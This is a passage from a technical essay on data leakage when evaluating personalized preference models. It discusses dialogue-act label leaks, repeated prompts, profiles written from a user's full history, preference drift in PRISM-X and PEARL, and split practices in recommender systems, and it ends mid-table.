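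That label is the correct answer if the speaker continues with the same act and the wrong one if the act changes. Amini and colleagues call the two cases continuations and transitions. A model that copies the neighbour gains on continuations and loses on transitions, and its overall change is

$$\Delta = \pi_C\, \Delta_C + (1 - \pi_C)\, \Delta_T$$

where *π_C* is the share of continuations, and *Δ_C* and *Δ_T* are the changes on continuations and transitions. Transitions are far more common. Continuations make up 13.5% of the cases in SGD, a collection of conversations with virtual assistants, 9.9% in STAR, where crowd workers played the assistant, and 23.2% in AMI, which consists of recorded meetings. In SGD, a loss of one point on transitions is therefore enough to cancel a gain of more than six points on continuations.

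The official versions of all three data sets keep each dialogue or meeting on one side of the split, so the researchers introduced the leak themselves. They trained one version of a simple word-frequency classifier only on other dialogues. For a second version, they replaced some of the training examples with examples from the test dialogue, keeping the training set the same size and the mix of labels almost the same. They chose the swapped examples at random and repeated the procedure five times. A given test example therefore had its predecessor in the training set on some runs and not on others, which let them compare results for the same example under both conditions.

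Including the predecessor in training improved predictions on continuations and worsened them on transitions in all three data sets. In AMI, it raised the log probability of the correct act by 0.22 on continuations (multiplying the probability by about 1.25) and lowered it by 0.07 on transitions (multiplying it by about 0.93).

Several controls show that the neighbour's label caused this:

- As a placebo, they used an example from further back in the same dialogue, with no utterances in common with the test example. It had no detectable effect on continuations and only a slight negative effect on transitions in AMI.
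- When they purged the two examples on either side of the test example from training, 84–93% of the gain on continuations disappeared. Purging the same number of other examples from the dialogue, matched by label, changed almost nothing.
- When they shuffled the labels of the leaked examples within each dialogue, the gain vanished in SGD and AMI. About a quarter of it survived in STAR, where the assistant's turns follow templates and a shuffled label is often right by chance.

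A classifier that looks up the ten most similar training examples copied far more than the word-frequency classifier. The neighbour had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, in any data set. Amini and colleagues call that result inconclusive, and in SGD the model was already so accurate that it had little room to improve.

They then tested two language models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with four labelled examples in the prompt. They retrieved the examples most similar to the test example, once from a pool that included earlier turns of the same dialogue and once from a pool that excluded them. With the first pool and a word-matching search, the predecessor was among the four examples in about 98% of SGD cases and 99% of AMI cases. A search based on a neural text encoder retrieved it less often, in 43% of SGD cases and 84% of AMI cases, but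 the researchers didn't run the language models on the examples it retrieved.

In AMI, the leaked examples again raised the probability of the correct act on continuations, by a geometric mean factor of more than ten, and cut it to roughly half on transitions. When the act changed, Qwen wrongly repeated the previous one 34% of the time with the leak and 10% without it. The effects in SGD were smaller, and some individual results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

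Despite these effects, overall accuracy changed only by between −0.05 and +0.04, falling in most of the SGD comparisons and rising in AMI. Splitting randomly by example gave equally mixed results for the word-frequency classifier, with lower overall scores in SGD and STAR and higher ones in AMI. A leak can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while leaving its overall accuracy flat or even lowering it. Excluding the test dialogue also did no detectable harm in SGD, where examples from other dialogues were still useful.

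Amini and colleagues reviewed 78 studies that predict from a window of dialogue. Four were confirmed to have split their data by example or window, and another 22 didn't clearly state how they split it. Amini and colleagues didn't re-evaluate any published system, so their results don't show whether published scores are inflated, or by how much.

### From dialogue acts to preferences

The reversal on transitions doesn't apply to pairs from a single turn. A neighbouring dialogue act can suggest the wrong answer, but if Ana prefers A to B and B to C, and both verdicts come from the same ratings, she must also prefer A to C. The transcript of a later turn is just as reliable a guide to which response won the opening turn. A model that copies the leaked answers exactly won't be systematically wrong on any group of test pairs, so these leaks should raise accuracy, if they change it at all.

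Labels from other turns behave more like dialogue acts. Turn 3 offers two new responses, so a model can't copy a label from another turn, but it can carry over a pattern such as "she took the shorter one". This improves the prediction if Ana takes the shorter one again and worsens it if she now wants detail. The net effect is probably more favourable than in the dialogue data, since a preference for short or long replies presumably persists from one turn to the next more often than a dialogue act does. If it persisted in 70% of turns, a gain of ten points on those and a loss of ten on the rest would give a net gain of four. Nobody has published the actual share of turns in which it persists for PRISM or Community Alignment.

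The placebo result is mildly reassuring about the weaker links. For the word-frequency classifier, almost all of the effect came from the immediate neighbours, and an example from elsewhere in the dialogue did very little. If preferences behave the same way, most leakage would come from pairs in the same turn or adjacent turns, and a shared topic or mood would add less. That is a big assumption, because a dialogue act depends mostly on what somebody has just said, whereas a mood or an opinion on a topic can last for a whole conversation.

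The type of model is likely to matter too. Classifiers that look up similar examples and language models that receive them in the prompt copied the most, and personalized systems that retrieve a user's past comparisons work in much the same way. Retrieval by similarity will tend to select pairs from the test conversation if the split leaves them available, as well as pairs from any other conversation where the user asked nearly the same question.

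## Near-duplicate prompts from the same user

Putting each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set doesn't remove all the overlap, because people repeat requests in new conversations. Suppose Ana asks for a letter to her landlord and chooses between two drafts. A month later the landlord still hasn't replied, so she pastes the same request into a new chat and compares two new drafts. Her first choice may help a model predict her second.

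That counts as leakage only if the developer claims that the model can handle requests Ana has never made before.

### Why people repeat themselves

Chatbot Arena attracts people who have a favourite test question because, as Ryan and colleagues note, many of its users come to test and judge models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's rankings, mentions the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" Someone who asks every new model this will presumably pick whichever answer is correct, so their choices reveal little about their taste.

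Other repeats are retries. A user who dislikes both replies may start again with the same prompt or a slightly different one. Retries probably come soon after the original, and the user may want something different from the first replies.

Templates are fixed instructions with a slot for new text. They are very common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations with no preference labels. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single template in 81,196 of its conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in the later data to identically worded requests for tasks such as translation. Much of this seems to come from scripts, which don't compare replies, so preference data should contain fewer templated prompts, though people can paste in templates too.

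Finally, prompts can repeat because the study supplies them. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Community Alignment gave annotators a ready-made opening prompt in about 2% of cases. This was meant to get different people to respond to the same prompt, so these repeats mostly occur across users rather than within one user's data.

### How common it is

The best figure for repeated prompts in preference data comes from PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from Arena and PRISM. Its Arena part has 1,338 pairs, each from a separate conversation, but only 1,170 unique queries, so 168 pairs (12.6%) repeat a query already in the set.

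Ryan and colleagues don't say whether they counted unique queries within each user or across the whole data set. All 168 repeats are users repeating themselves if the count was within users, but some are different users asking the same thing if it was across the data set. Either way, same-user repeats can account for at most 12.6%, assuming that "unique" refers to the exact text. The true figure is above zero, because the median user has 7 conversations and 6 unique queries, and those medians would be equal if nobody had repeated a query.

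Counting reworded prompts would raise this figure. The raw data probably also has more repeats, because Ryan and colleagues filtered out queries that only test a model's ability, the kind people seem most likely to reuse.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports higher rates for Arena as a whole. It covers 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including close rewordings. The researchers used raw traffic because Arena had already removed duplicates from the proprietary data it releases, which would have made the count too low.

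These figures pool all users, so they don't show how often a single user repeats a prompt. A riddle typed by a thousand different people counts the same way as a prompt that one person keeps repeating. There doesn't seem to be a published per-user count for newer Arena data.

Rates also depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) dropped duplicates and empty prompts, which reduced 3.2 million WildChat conversations to 2.3 million unique prompts, a 28% cut. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) also removed conversations that were merely similar, for a 47% cut. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out English conversations with frequently repeated seven-word sequences, for a 76% cut. The studies used different versions of WildChat, which explains part of the difference.

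Dialogue research has a similar problem, though it doesn't come from users repeating themselves. In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog, a standard collection of everyday conversations, had exact copies in the training set, as did 101 validation dialogues. They removed all of these test and validation dialogues before tuning or scoring any model. The official split had put each dialogue in only one set, but this didn't prevent the overlap because the collection contained some dialogues more than once.

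### Finding and grouping the repeats

An evaluator can begin by comparing the opening messages of each user's conversations. Later messages are less reliable for finding near-duplicates because "make it shorter" can follow almost any request. Comparing full transcripts would obscure a repeated opening when long, different replies follow it.

The next step is to normalize the text by lowercasing it, removing punctuation and collapsing extra spaces. Exact matches are then easy to find. Wen and colleagues recommend hashing, which turns each text into a short code that is the same for identical texts.

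Reworded prompts need a measure of similarity. A simple one is the number of different words that two prompts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Word overlap misses paraphrases that use different words. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can catch those. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted two prompts as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Embeddings can also produce false matches, because they may place a request for arguments in favour of a policy very close to a request for arguments against it.

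No threshold suits every data set, so someone has to read the borderline cases. The evaluator sorts the candidate pairs by similarity, reads a few dozen on either side of a provisional threshold, and judges whether knowing the user's choice for one prompt would reveal much about their choice for the other. Prompts that reuse a template are hard to judge. If Ana asks every week for a translation of a different text, the model should learn her preference for literal translations, even though nine tenths of the wording is the same.

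The evaluator then joins the matches into groups. Suppose Ana has sent these prompts in three conversations, and the threshold is 0.8:

```
A: Write a short letter to my landlord about the broken heating
B: Write a short letter to my landlord about the broken heating and the damp
C: Write a letter to my landlord about the heating and the damp
```

A and B share 11 of their 13 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.85. B and C also share 11 of 13. A and C share only 9 of 13, or 0.69, so they don't match. All three conversations still have to go on the same side of the split, because if A is in training and C is in the test set, B will match a conversation on the other side whichever set it goes in.

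In graph terms, each conversation is a point, each match is a line between two points, and a group is all the points connected by lines, directly or through other points. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, form groups the same way to split biochemical data, where many molecules are slight variants of one another. They warn that chains of matches can link most of the data set into one group, which may make a balanced split impossible.

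Their remedy is to cut large groups into tightly linked clusters and assign whole clusters to training or test. Some matches still cross the split, so they delete every training item that matches a test item. On data about antimicrobial peptides, their method gave lower scores than a random split. With preference data, these deletions could leave too little training data for a user who has only seven pairs.

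Much of the rest of their method is about speed, which hardly matters within a single user's data. The median Community Alignment annotator has 26 conversations, which form only 325 pairs, so an evaluator can check them all. Speed matters when the evaluator also looks for matches between users. Claims about prompts that are new to the whole system require this wider search, because the shared part of a model learns from every user's choices.

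A similarity threshold that is too loose groups prompts that share only a stock opening, such as "write me a". One group may then contain most of a user's history, leaving little for the other side of the train-test split. Accuracy will drop because the model has too little to learn from, and the evaluator may mistake this drop for the effect of removing leakage.

If the threshold is too strict, grouping finds little beyond the exact matches. Evaluators can detect this by finding the most similar training prompt for each test prompt and reading the closest pairs. If these include obvious rewordings, the threshold should be lowered. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports a check of this kind. After near-duplicates were removed and the data was split by user, the overlap in seven-word sequences between opening prompts in training and test was 4.19%.

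*Would this change your answer?* (2026) groups WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. This stops a template from dominating the data, but the remaining prompts from a group can still end up on both sides of a split.

This also depends on knowing who the user is. WildChat links conversations by hashed IP address, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* advises caution with user-level results for that reason. If two people share an address, a repeat by one will look like a repeat by the other.

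### How a repeat changes the score

Labels for pairs from the same turn can logically determine each other, but labels from repeated prompts usually can't, because the user sees new responses. Even in PRISM, where 21 models supplied the opening responses, two random sets of four models would share two or more only about 15% of the time. A feature of the preferred response carries over instead, such as its length or its answer to the riddle.

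That feature may lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose Ana chose the shorter letter in March, the landlord ignored it, and in April she chooses the longer one. A model that looks up her most similar past request will find the one from March and predict that she will choose the shorter letter again. Leaked labels led the dialogue-act models to wrong predictions in the same way.

The net effect depends on three numbers. Let *f* be the share of test pairs whose prompt has an earlier copy in the user's history, *q* how often the earlier choice points to the right response, and *a* the model's accuracy on those pairs without the copy. If the model always follows the earlier choice, its overall accuracy changes by

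$$\Delta = f\,(q - a)$$

PersonalRewardBench allows a rough upper estimate of *f*. Ryan and colleagues put the first 70% of each user's conversations in the context set and the last 30% in the target set. This keeps later choices out of the context set, but an earlier copy of a target prompt can still be in it. Suppose all 168 extra copies are same-user repeats, no query occurs more than twice, and the copies are scattered at random. Then 336 of the 1,338 pairs share a query with another pair, and for a target pair, that other pair is in the context set 70% of the time, so *f* is about 0.18. The true share of exact repeats is probably lower, since a quick retry will often fall in the same set as the original.

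With its largest judge model, SynthesizeMe reached about 62% accuracy on the Arena data. If *a* is 62%, a *q* of 0.8 would add 3.2 points to overall accuracy, and a *q* of 0.5 would subtract 2.2. SynthesizeMe led the best competing judge in that comparison by 4.4 points, so repeats could matter. But Ryan and colleagues didn't measure *q* or score repeated prompts separately, so there is no evidence that repeats produced any of that lead.

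Reward-model benchmarks don't settle the question either. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* mostly from unreleased WildChat prompts, and leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They checked their prompts for overlap with twenty chatbot benchmarks. The drop doesn't establish that familiar prompts had raised the earlier scores, because they did not test what happens when prompts similar to a reward model's training data are removed.

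In RewardBench, a model chooses between two responses, while in RewardBench 2 it mostly picks the best of four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. If its errors were independent, a model that is right on 90% of pairs would rank the best response above all three others only 73% of the time, a drop of 17 points from the change in format alone. RewardBench 2 also covers harder subjects.

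Another result from Malik and colleagues does hint at overfitting. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for outside models than for models they trained themselves, and they suggest that outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version. That concerns a public benchmark as a whole, though, and is weak evidence about one user's repeated prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment with three versions of a chatbot, trained with 0%, 30% and 70% of their data taken from Arena. On a set of 500 Arena prompts, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, as judged by another language model. Their scores on a general knowledge test didn't improve. Training on the same kind of prompts clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated prompts from that of general familiarity with what Arena users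 ask.

### When repetition is part of real use

A good objection to removing repeats is that real users do repeat themselves. If a fifth of Ana's requests repeat earlier ones, a test without repeats misrepresents what she asks for and gives the model no credit for retaining information about what she liked.

The solution is to keep the repeats and report two accuracies, one for prompts that match something in the user's history and one for prompts that don't. Suppose a model gets 80% on repeated prompts and 60% on new ones. Its overall accuracy would be 63.6% with 18% repeats, 61% with 5%, and 68% with 40%. Readers who have both accuracies can calculate the overall accuracy for their own users, which they can't do from a single pooled figure.

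The non-personalized baseline also needs separate figures for repeated and new prompts. If personalization helps only on repeated prompts, the model may do little more than repeat the user's past choices, and a simple lookup might perform as well. A gain on new prompts is much better evidence that the model has learned the user's taste.

Splitting the results by date makes this kind of reporting almost unavoidable, because a prompt that Ana sent in March and again in June falls on both sides of any cutoff between the two dates. The evaluator can either mark the June comparison as a repeat or delete the March one from her history. Marking keeps all the data, but the group of repeats may be very small. On the generous estimate above, the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench would have about 70 such target pairs, and an accuracy measured on 70 pairs has a margin of error of around ten points.

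## Later ratings and profiles built from the full history

Assigning data to training or test at random mixes the dates, even if the evaluator keeps each conversation whole and groups repeated prompts together. A model tested on Ana's choice in March may therefore have learned from her choices in June.

If her taste changed at the start of March, her June choices reflect the new taste, and the model can apply it to the March conversation. In real use, the model would have had only her older choices in March and would have kept mispredicting her preferences until she had made some new choices.

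Later ratings also show how Ana uses the rating scale. This matters when a model learns from the ratings themselves, though it doesn't affect which response wins a pair. If her early ratings cluster around 80 and her later ones around 60, a 70 is low by her early standard but high by her later one.

Comments can leak a preference more directly. PRISM participants could write feedback on a conversation after finishing it, and a comment like "I liked that it didn't take sides" nearly reveals which reply they chose. A later opinion of the same answer can also leak the first. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that asks people to reconsider a chatbot's answer later, when they may have seen how its advice turned out. The second evaluation is valuable data, but a model shouldn't have it when predicting the first.

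Later ratings by other users can also leak, through the shared part of the model. Recommender-system researchers have studied this problem much more closely.

### A change of taste halfway through

Suppose Ana has ten conversations and compares one long reply with one short reply in each. In the first five, she is planning a trip and always chooses the long reply. In the next five, she asks about work after starting a new job and always chooses the short one. Because each conversation has only one comparison, nothing can leak between comparisons from the same conversation.

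Three rules can stand in for a personalized model. The majority rule predicts the length she chose more often in the context set. The topic rule predicts the length she chose in conversations on the same topic, or follows the majority rule if there are none. The latest-choice rule predicts her most recent choice in the context set. The table gives each rule's average accuracy over all possible random splits and its accuracy when the earliest conversations form the context set.

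| Rule | Random, 5 context and 5 test | Chronological, 5 and 5 | Random, 7 context and 3 test | Chronological, 7 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 36% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Topic | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Latest choice | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

When the chronological cut comes after the fifth conversation, the context set contains only long choices and every rule fails. Under a random split, the context set almost always includes at least one choice from each period, so the topic rule appears nearly perfect. The majority rule does worse than guessing even under a random split, because moving long choices into the test set leaves more short choices than long ones in the context set.

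If the cut comes after the seventh conversation, Ana has already shown her new taste twice. The topic and latest-choice rules now get everything right, so a chronological split doesn't penalize a model for a change that was visible in the earlier conversations. The random split underestimates the latest-choice rule, because the rule has to predict trip-planning choices from work ones. Mixing the dates can therefore make a score too high or too low.

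If one user in twenty changed this sharply at the first cut and everyone else stayed the same, a random split would raise the topic rule's average accuracy by about five points. Cai and colleagues reported gains of under one point from personalization on PRISM. Few real changes would be as complete or as badly timed, so the usual effect should be much smaller.

### Profiles written from all the data

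An evaluator can split the pairs correctly and still leak the answers through something computed before the split. This mistake is easy to make with written profiles, because generating them takes many language model calls and developers would rather do it once.

A leaked profile can raise accuracy even if the user's taste never changes. Suppose Ben doesn't care about length, so his ten choices between a long and a short reply are effectively coin flips. A developer looks at all ten, sees which length he chose more often, and writes "prefers long answers" or "prefers short answers" in his profile. The evaluator then tests the profile on three of the ten pairs. For an even number of choices *n*, its expected accuracy is

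$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

This is 62% with ten choices and 58% with 22, the median in the filtered PRISM data. A profile written from the seven context pairs alone would average 50%, which is the correct score. A longer profile can draw on tone, format and many other traits, so it has more ways to fit random patterns in the test pairs. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect for personalized preference models.

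Kirk and colleagues built the *PRISM-X* profiles from each participant's full history. They gave GPT-4o the participant's demographics, self-written preferences and PRISM conversations. They instructed it to compare every chosen reply with the rejected ones and to pay particular attention to the participant's feedback. One profile describes a retired man who favours concise, factual replies and tends to reject wordy or opinionated ones.

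This was harmless in *PRISM-X* because the test conversations took place two years later. But if another researcher used the same profiles to predict held-out pairs from the original PRISM data, the answers would already have been in GPT-4o's input. Participants' stated preferences would be safe to use, since they were written before the first conversation. In 2025, participants could edit those statements, but only after finishing all their new conversations, so the edited versions shouldn't be used to predict the 2025 choices.

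*HorizonBench* suggests how much one leaked sentence could raise a model's accuracy. Its simulated users mention events that changed their preferences without stating the new preference. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. A profile written from the full history could easily contain such a sentence, such as "now prefers short answers". The gain for real users may be quite different, since the benchmark used five-option questions about simulated people.

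Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, where they trained models to write a user's next message. They reserved a fixed block of each user's earlier interactions and kept it separate from everything the model would have to predict. A language model wrote the persona from that block alone. They applied this to 1,288 PRISM participants with at least six conversations each. The same procedure would work for predicting preferences, provided the reserved block also comes before the target pairs in time.

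Other things that developers derive from a user's history need the same care:

- **Memory summaries.** A chatbot's memory may be rewritten after every conversation, so the saved version reflects all of them. Deleting the test conversations afterwards doesn't remove what the summary took from them. The evaluator has to start with an empty memory and replay only the context conversations.
- **User embeddings.** In *PRISM-X*, the personalized model represented each person by ten learned weights, which it used to blend ten shared components. The evaluator has to learn those weights from context pairs only. If the shared components or the language model were also trained on the target pairs, they need retraining too.
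- **Retrieved examples.** The search index should contain only context pairs. This applies equally to stored notes about the user, because a note attached to an early conversation may have been written later.
- **Normalized ratings.** Developers often subtract a user's average rating and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. Both figures should come from the context set. If Ana's context ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a 75 is half a standard deviation below her average. If her full history averages 70 with a standard deviation of 15, the same 75 is a third of a standard deviation above it, and a disliked response has become a liked one.
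- **Tuned settings.** Developers should choose the wording of the profile prompt, the number of examples and the learning rate using validation pairs taken from the context set, or using other users.

Tuning separately for each user is especially risky because each user has so few target pairs. Suppose a developer writes two profiles for Ana that each have a 60% chance of getting any given pair right, with independent errors. If the developer keeps whichever profile does better on her ten target pairs, the chosen profile's expected score on those pairs is about 69%, even though the two profiles are equally good.

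### What happened when PRISM participants returned

The harm from later ratings depends on how quickly people's preferences about AI responses change. *PRISM-X*, the largest direct follow-up, brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. Among those who returned, the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025.

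Participants' stated preferences had changed much less. Kirk and colleagues showed each person the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to update it, 46.8% edited it, changing about 121 characters on average. The researchers also sorted the topics in these descriptions into 20 groups. Only the desire for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

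This is decent evidence that people's broad principles are stable. It is weaker evidence that their choices between particular replies are stable, because someone can want honest, polite answers in both years and still switch from preferring long ones to preferring short ones. People may also find it easy to agree with something they wrote themselves.

The returning participants also wrote new prompts and, for each one, chose among replies from four models without knowing which model produced each reply. The first model had been fine-tuned on the 2023 ratings with an embedding for each person. The second had been fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, the third had no extra preference training, and the fourth received the person's demographics or written profile in its prompt.

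Participants chose the personalized fine-tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the model without extra training in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. Chance would be 25%. Ratings from 2023 were therefore still useful two years later, though most of the benefit came from pooling everyone's ratings. The personalized model's lead over the pooled one narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. According to the fitted model, people choosing between just those two would have picked the personalized reply about 53% of the time.

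These figures come from participants judging replies the models wrote, so they are not prediction accuracies. Length also affected the choices, and an extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personalized model still had a significant advantage over the model without extra training after the researchers adjusted for length. Without a matching experiment from 2023, we can't tell whether its lead over the pooled model is small because tastes changed or because the method never learned much about individuals.

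A second experiment came closer to predicting choices. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, self-written preferences and description of their values, all from 2023, and asked it to rank the four conversations that the person had just ranked. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its ranking and the person's was 0.22, which means it put about 61% of pairs in the right order.

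For this task, GPT-4o received what people had said about themselves but not their 2023 ratings, so *PRISM-X* doesn't show how accurately a preference model trained on someone's 2023 choices would predict their 2025 choices. The result also doesn't separate how much the profile helped from GPT-4o's general judgment of what makes a good conversation.

Participants in the same experiment both ranked and rated the four conversations within a trial, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Their overall agreement was equivalent to putting nearly 80% of pairs in the same order. People therefore contradict themselves within minutes, so a model can fail to predict later choices even if the person's taste hasn't changed.

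### Other evidence of changing preferences

*HorizonBench* has better repeated measurements, but they concern everyday life rather than AI responses. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In seven surveys, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences about things such as food, risk and planning. They also described an experience they were planning and chose six preferences that it might affect.

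The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that went ahead. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six preferences changed by at least three points. The average change among those ratings was 3.64 points. Some of this change is probably inconsistency like that seen in *PRISM-X*, and participants had picked preferences they expected the event to affect. Still, specific preferences can evidently change within weeks, even though broad statements about AI look stable over two years.

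Studies of repeated AI use are much smaller. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* compared eight people's immediate and delayed evaluations of chatbot answers over two weeks. This sample is large enough to try out the method but far too small to estimate how often preferences change. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals can shift considerably over months and that most measures for language models don't account for this. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) lists changing preferences and a long-running study with real people as future work.

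### Simulated drift in PEARL

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested how a system can recover when users' preferences change. The ratings came from real PRISM participants, but the changes in preference were artificial.

Their system chooses one of four recorded replies, receives the user's rating for only that reply, and keeps learning from these ratings. When its predictions for a user become unusually poor, it tries less familiar replies. It also increases its uncertainty about the features involved in the error, while keeping what it learned about other features. For instance, a user might start wanting shorter answers without caring less about accuracy.

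The researchers first trained the system on half of each user's data. They then reversed the ratings of 25%, 50% or 75% of users:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r_{\text{old}}$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a reply's rating of 0.85 becomes 0.15, so the user's favourite reply becomes their least favourite. A separate test also simulates "natural drift" by introducing the same reversal gradually over three passes through the data.

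With half the users reversed, PEARL's choices had an average rating of 0.641 after ten passes, compared with 0.601 for a system that always chose the reply with the highest predicted rating. After one pass, the lead was 0.4 points on a 100-point scale and wasn't statistically significant. With a quarter of users reversed, PEARL was 1.3 points behind after one pass, and with three quarters reversed it was 4.7 points ahead.

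The first pass is the closest to real use, because real users don't send the same prompts ten times and wait for the system to improve. Each later pass repeats earlier interactions, so the system may have already trained on the rating of the reply it is about to choose. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy interpret the later gains as cumulative learning, but they could also come from memorizing those ratings.

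They also describe real preference data as changing in some respects and not others. Their evidence is that, after the reversal, prediction errors were larger for users who had said they cared about qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, while creativity showed no such pattern. The users themselves hadn't changed, so this is evidence only about how the model recovers from reversed ratings. PRISM is also poorly suited to studying real drift, because it covers a short period and the filtered data has only about 3.3 interactions per user.

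Few studies have measured how much people's choices between AI responses really change over time. For data collected over a short period, such as PRISM, leaked profiles are probably a bigger problem than changing tastes, because a leaked profile inflates the score even when the user's taste is fixed.

To measure drift directly, researchers could show people the same pairs twice in one session and again some months later. If people agreed with their own earlier choices on 80% of pairs within the session and 72% after six months, the eight-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of drift beyond ordinary inconsistency.

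## What recommender-system research found about leaked evaluation data

Recommender systems suggest films, songs or products. Many use collaborative filtering, which means they suggest to each user what people with similar histories chose. A company can compare two recommenders by trying both on live customers, but few academic researchers can do this, so they use offline evaluation instead. They take a log of past behaviour, hide some of the choices, train a model on the rest, and check how high it ranks the hidden items. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 70% of published studies use this method.

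A common score is the hit rate, the share of test cases where the hidden item appears among the model's top suggestions, often the top 20. Another is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which also gives more credit when the item is nearer the top.

### How researchers split the log

A random split holds out a random share of the interactions for testing, regardless of when they took place. Leave-one-out usually holds out each user's last interaction and uses the rest for training. A single cut-off date, shared by all users, puts earlier interactions in the training set and later ones in the test set.

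The single cut-off is the least common of the three. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (Sun, 2023) classified 88 papers from the field's main conference between 2020 and 2022. Of these, 34.1% used random splits, 25.0% used leave-one-out and 19.5% used a single cut-off. Another 17% simulated a live system, mainly because they studied methods that require it, such as reinforcement learning.

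A September 2026 survey by Mancino and colleagues covered 517 papers and counted each data set in a paper separately, for 1,497 cases. Researchers split the data randomly in 35.8% of cases, held out one random interaction per user in 21.2%, and held out each user's last interaction in 14.5%. They held out a longer block of recent interactions in only 12.3%, and this figure seems to include splits with a separate boundary for each user. The newest papers in the survey date from 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

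Most research on sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from their ordered history, uses leave-one-out evaluation. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that of 75 such papers from 2022 to 2024, 77.3% used leave-one-out and 16% used a global cut-off.

### Why leave-one-out still leaks

Leave-one-out looks safe because the model never trains on anything a user did after their own test item. The problem comes from other users. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same film service, and the brackets mark their test items:

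```
        2018          2019         2020    2021          2022
Ana     films P, Q    [film R]
Ben     film P        film Q               films R, S    [film T]
```

Film R came out in 2019 and film S in 2021. The training data contains films P and Q for Ana, and P, Q, R and S for Ben. Because their histories are similar, the model predicts that Ana will like R and S.

R is the correct answer, but the model found it partly because Ben watched R two years after Ana did, and a real recommender in 2019 would not have had that information. S comes from the same leak. Ana couldn't have watched it in 2019, so it takes the place of a film she might have chosen. The same later data can therefore raise or lower a model's score.

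*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two users don't need to overlap in time. If Carol joins in 2021 and watches many of the same films as Ben, her choices can affect Ana's recommendations through his, even though Ana left before Carol joined.

A random split has the same problem and adds another, since the model can also train on Ana's own later choices.

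### Adding future data one year at a time

Ji and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this leak. They took ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp business reviews, Amazon music reviews, and Amazon electronics reviews. They tested four common models on users whose last interaction fell in the fifth year. BPR and NeuMF learn a set of numbers for each user and item, LightGCN works on the network of links between users and items, and SASRec reads each user's history in order.

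In the first run, the models trained on the first five years of data, excluding the test items. Each later run added another year, until the sixth included all ten. The test items stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the added training data. The first run still had some leakage, because the prediction for a test item from February could be affected by what other users did that December.

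When the training set included future data, all four models recommended items that did not exist yet. The researchers treated an item's first rating as its release date and counted how many of the top 20 recommendations came out after the test. Dividing their counts by the total number of recommendations gives the share of future items. When NeuMF was trained on all ten years, this share was about 20% on Amazon electronics. On Amazon music, it was between 7% and 12% across the four models, and on MovieLens it never rose above 2%.

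Ji and colleagues note that removing these items from the lists would not fix the test, because the model would still have learned from the later data. In a separate check, they kept the models' settings fixed and compared the lists from different runs. Adding future data changed the lists more than changing the random seed did, and the difference tended to grow with each added year.

Adding data sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The table gives the lowest and highest change in hit rate, relative to the first run, across the five runs with added data. A change of +20% would raise a hit rate from 10% to 12%.

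| Data set | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | −8.0% to +2.3% | −4.1% to +0.9% | −3.8% to +11.1% | −5.3% to +17.2% |
| Yelp | −17.8% to +9.2% | −6.1% to +18.3% | −0.3% to +10.8% | −13.6% to +1.9% |
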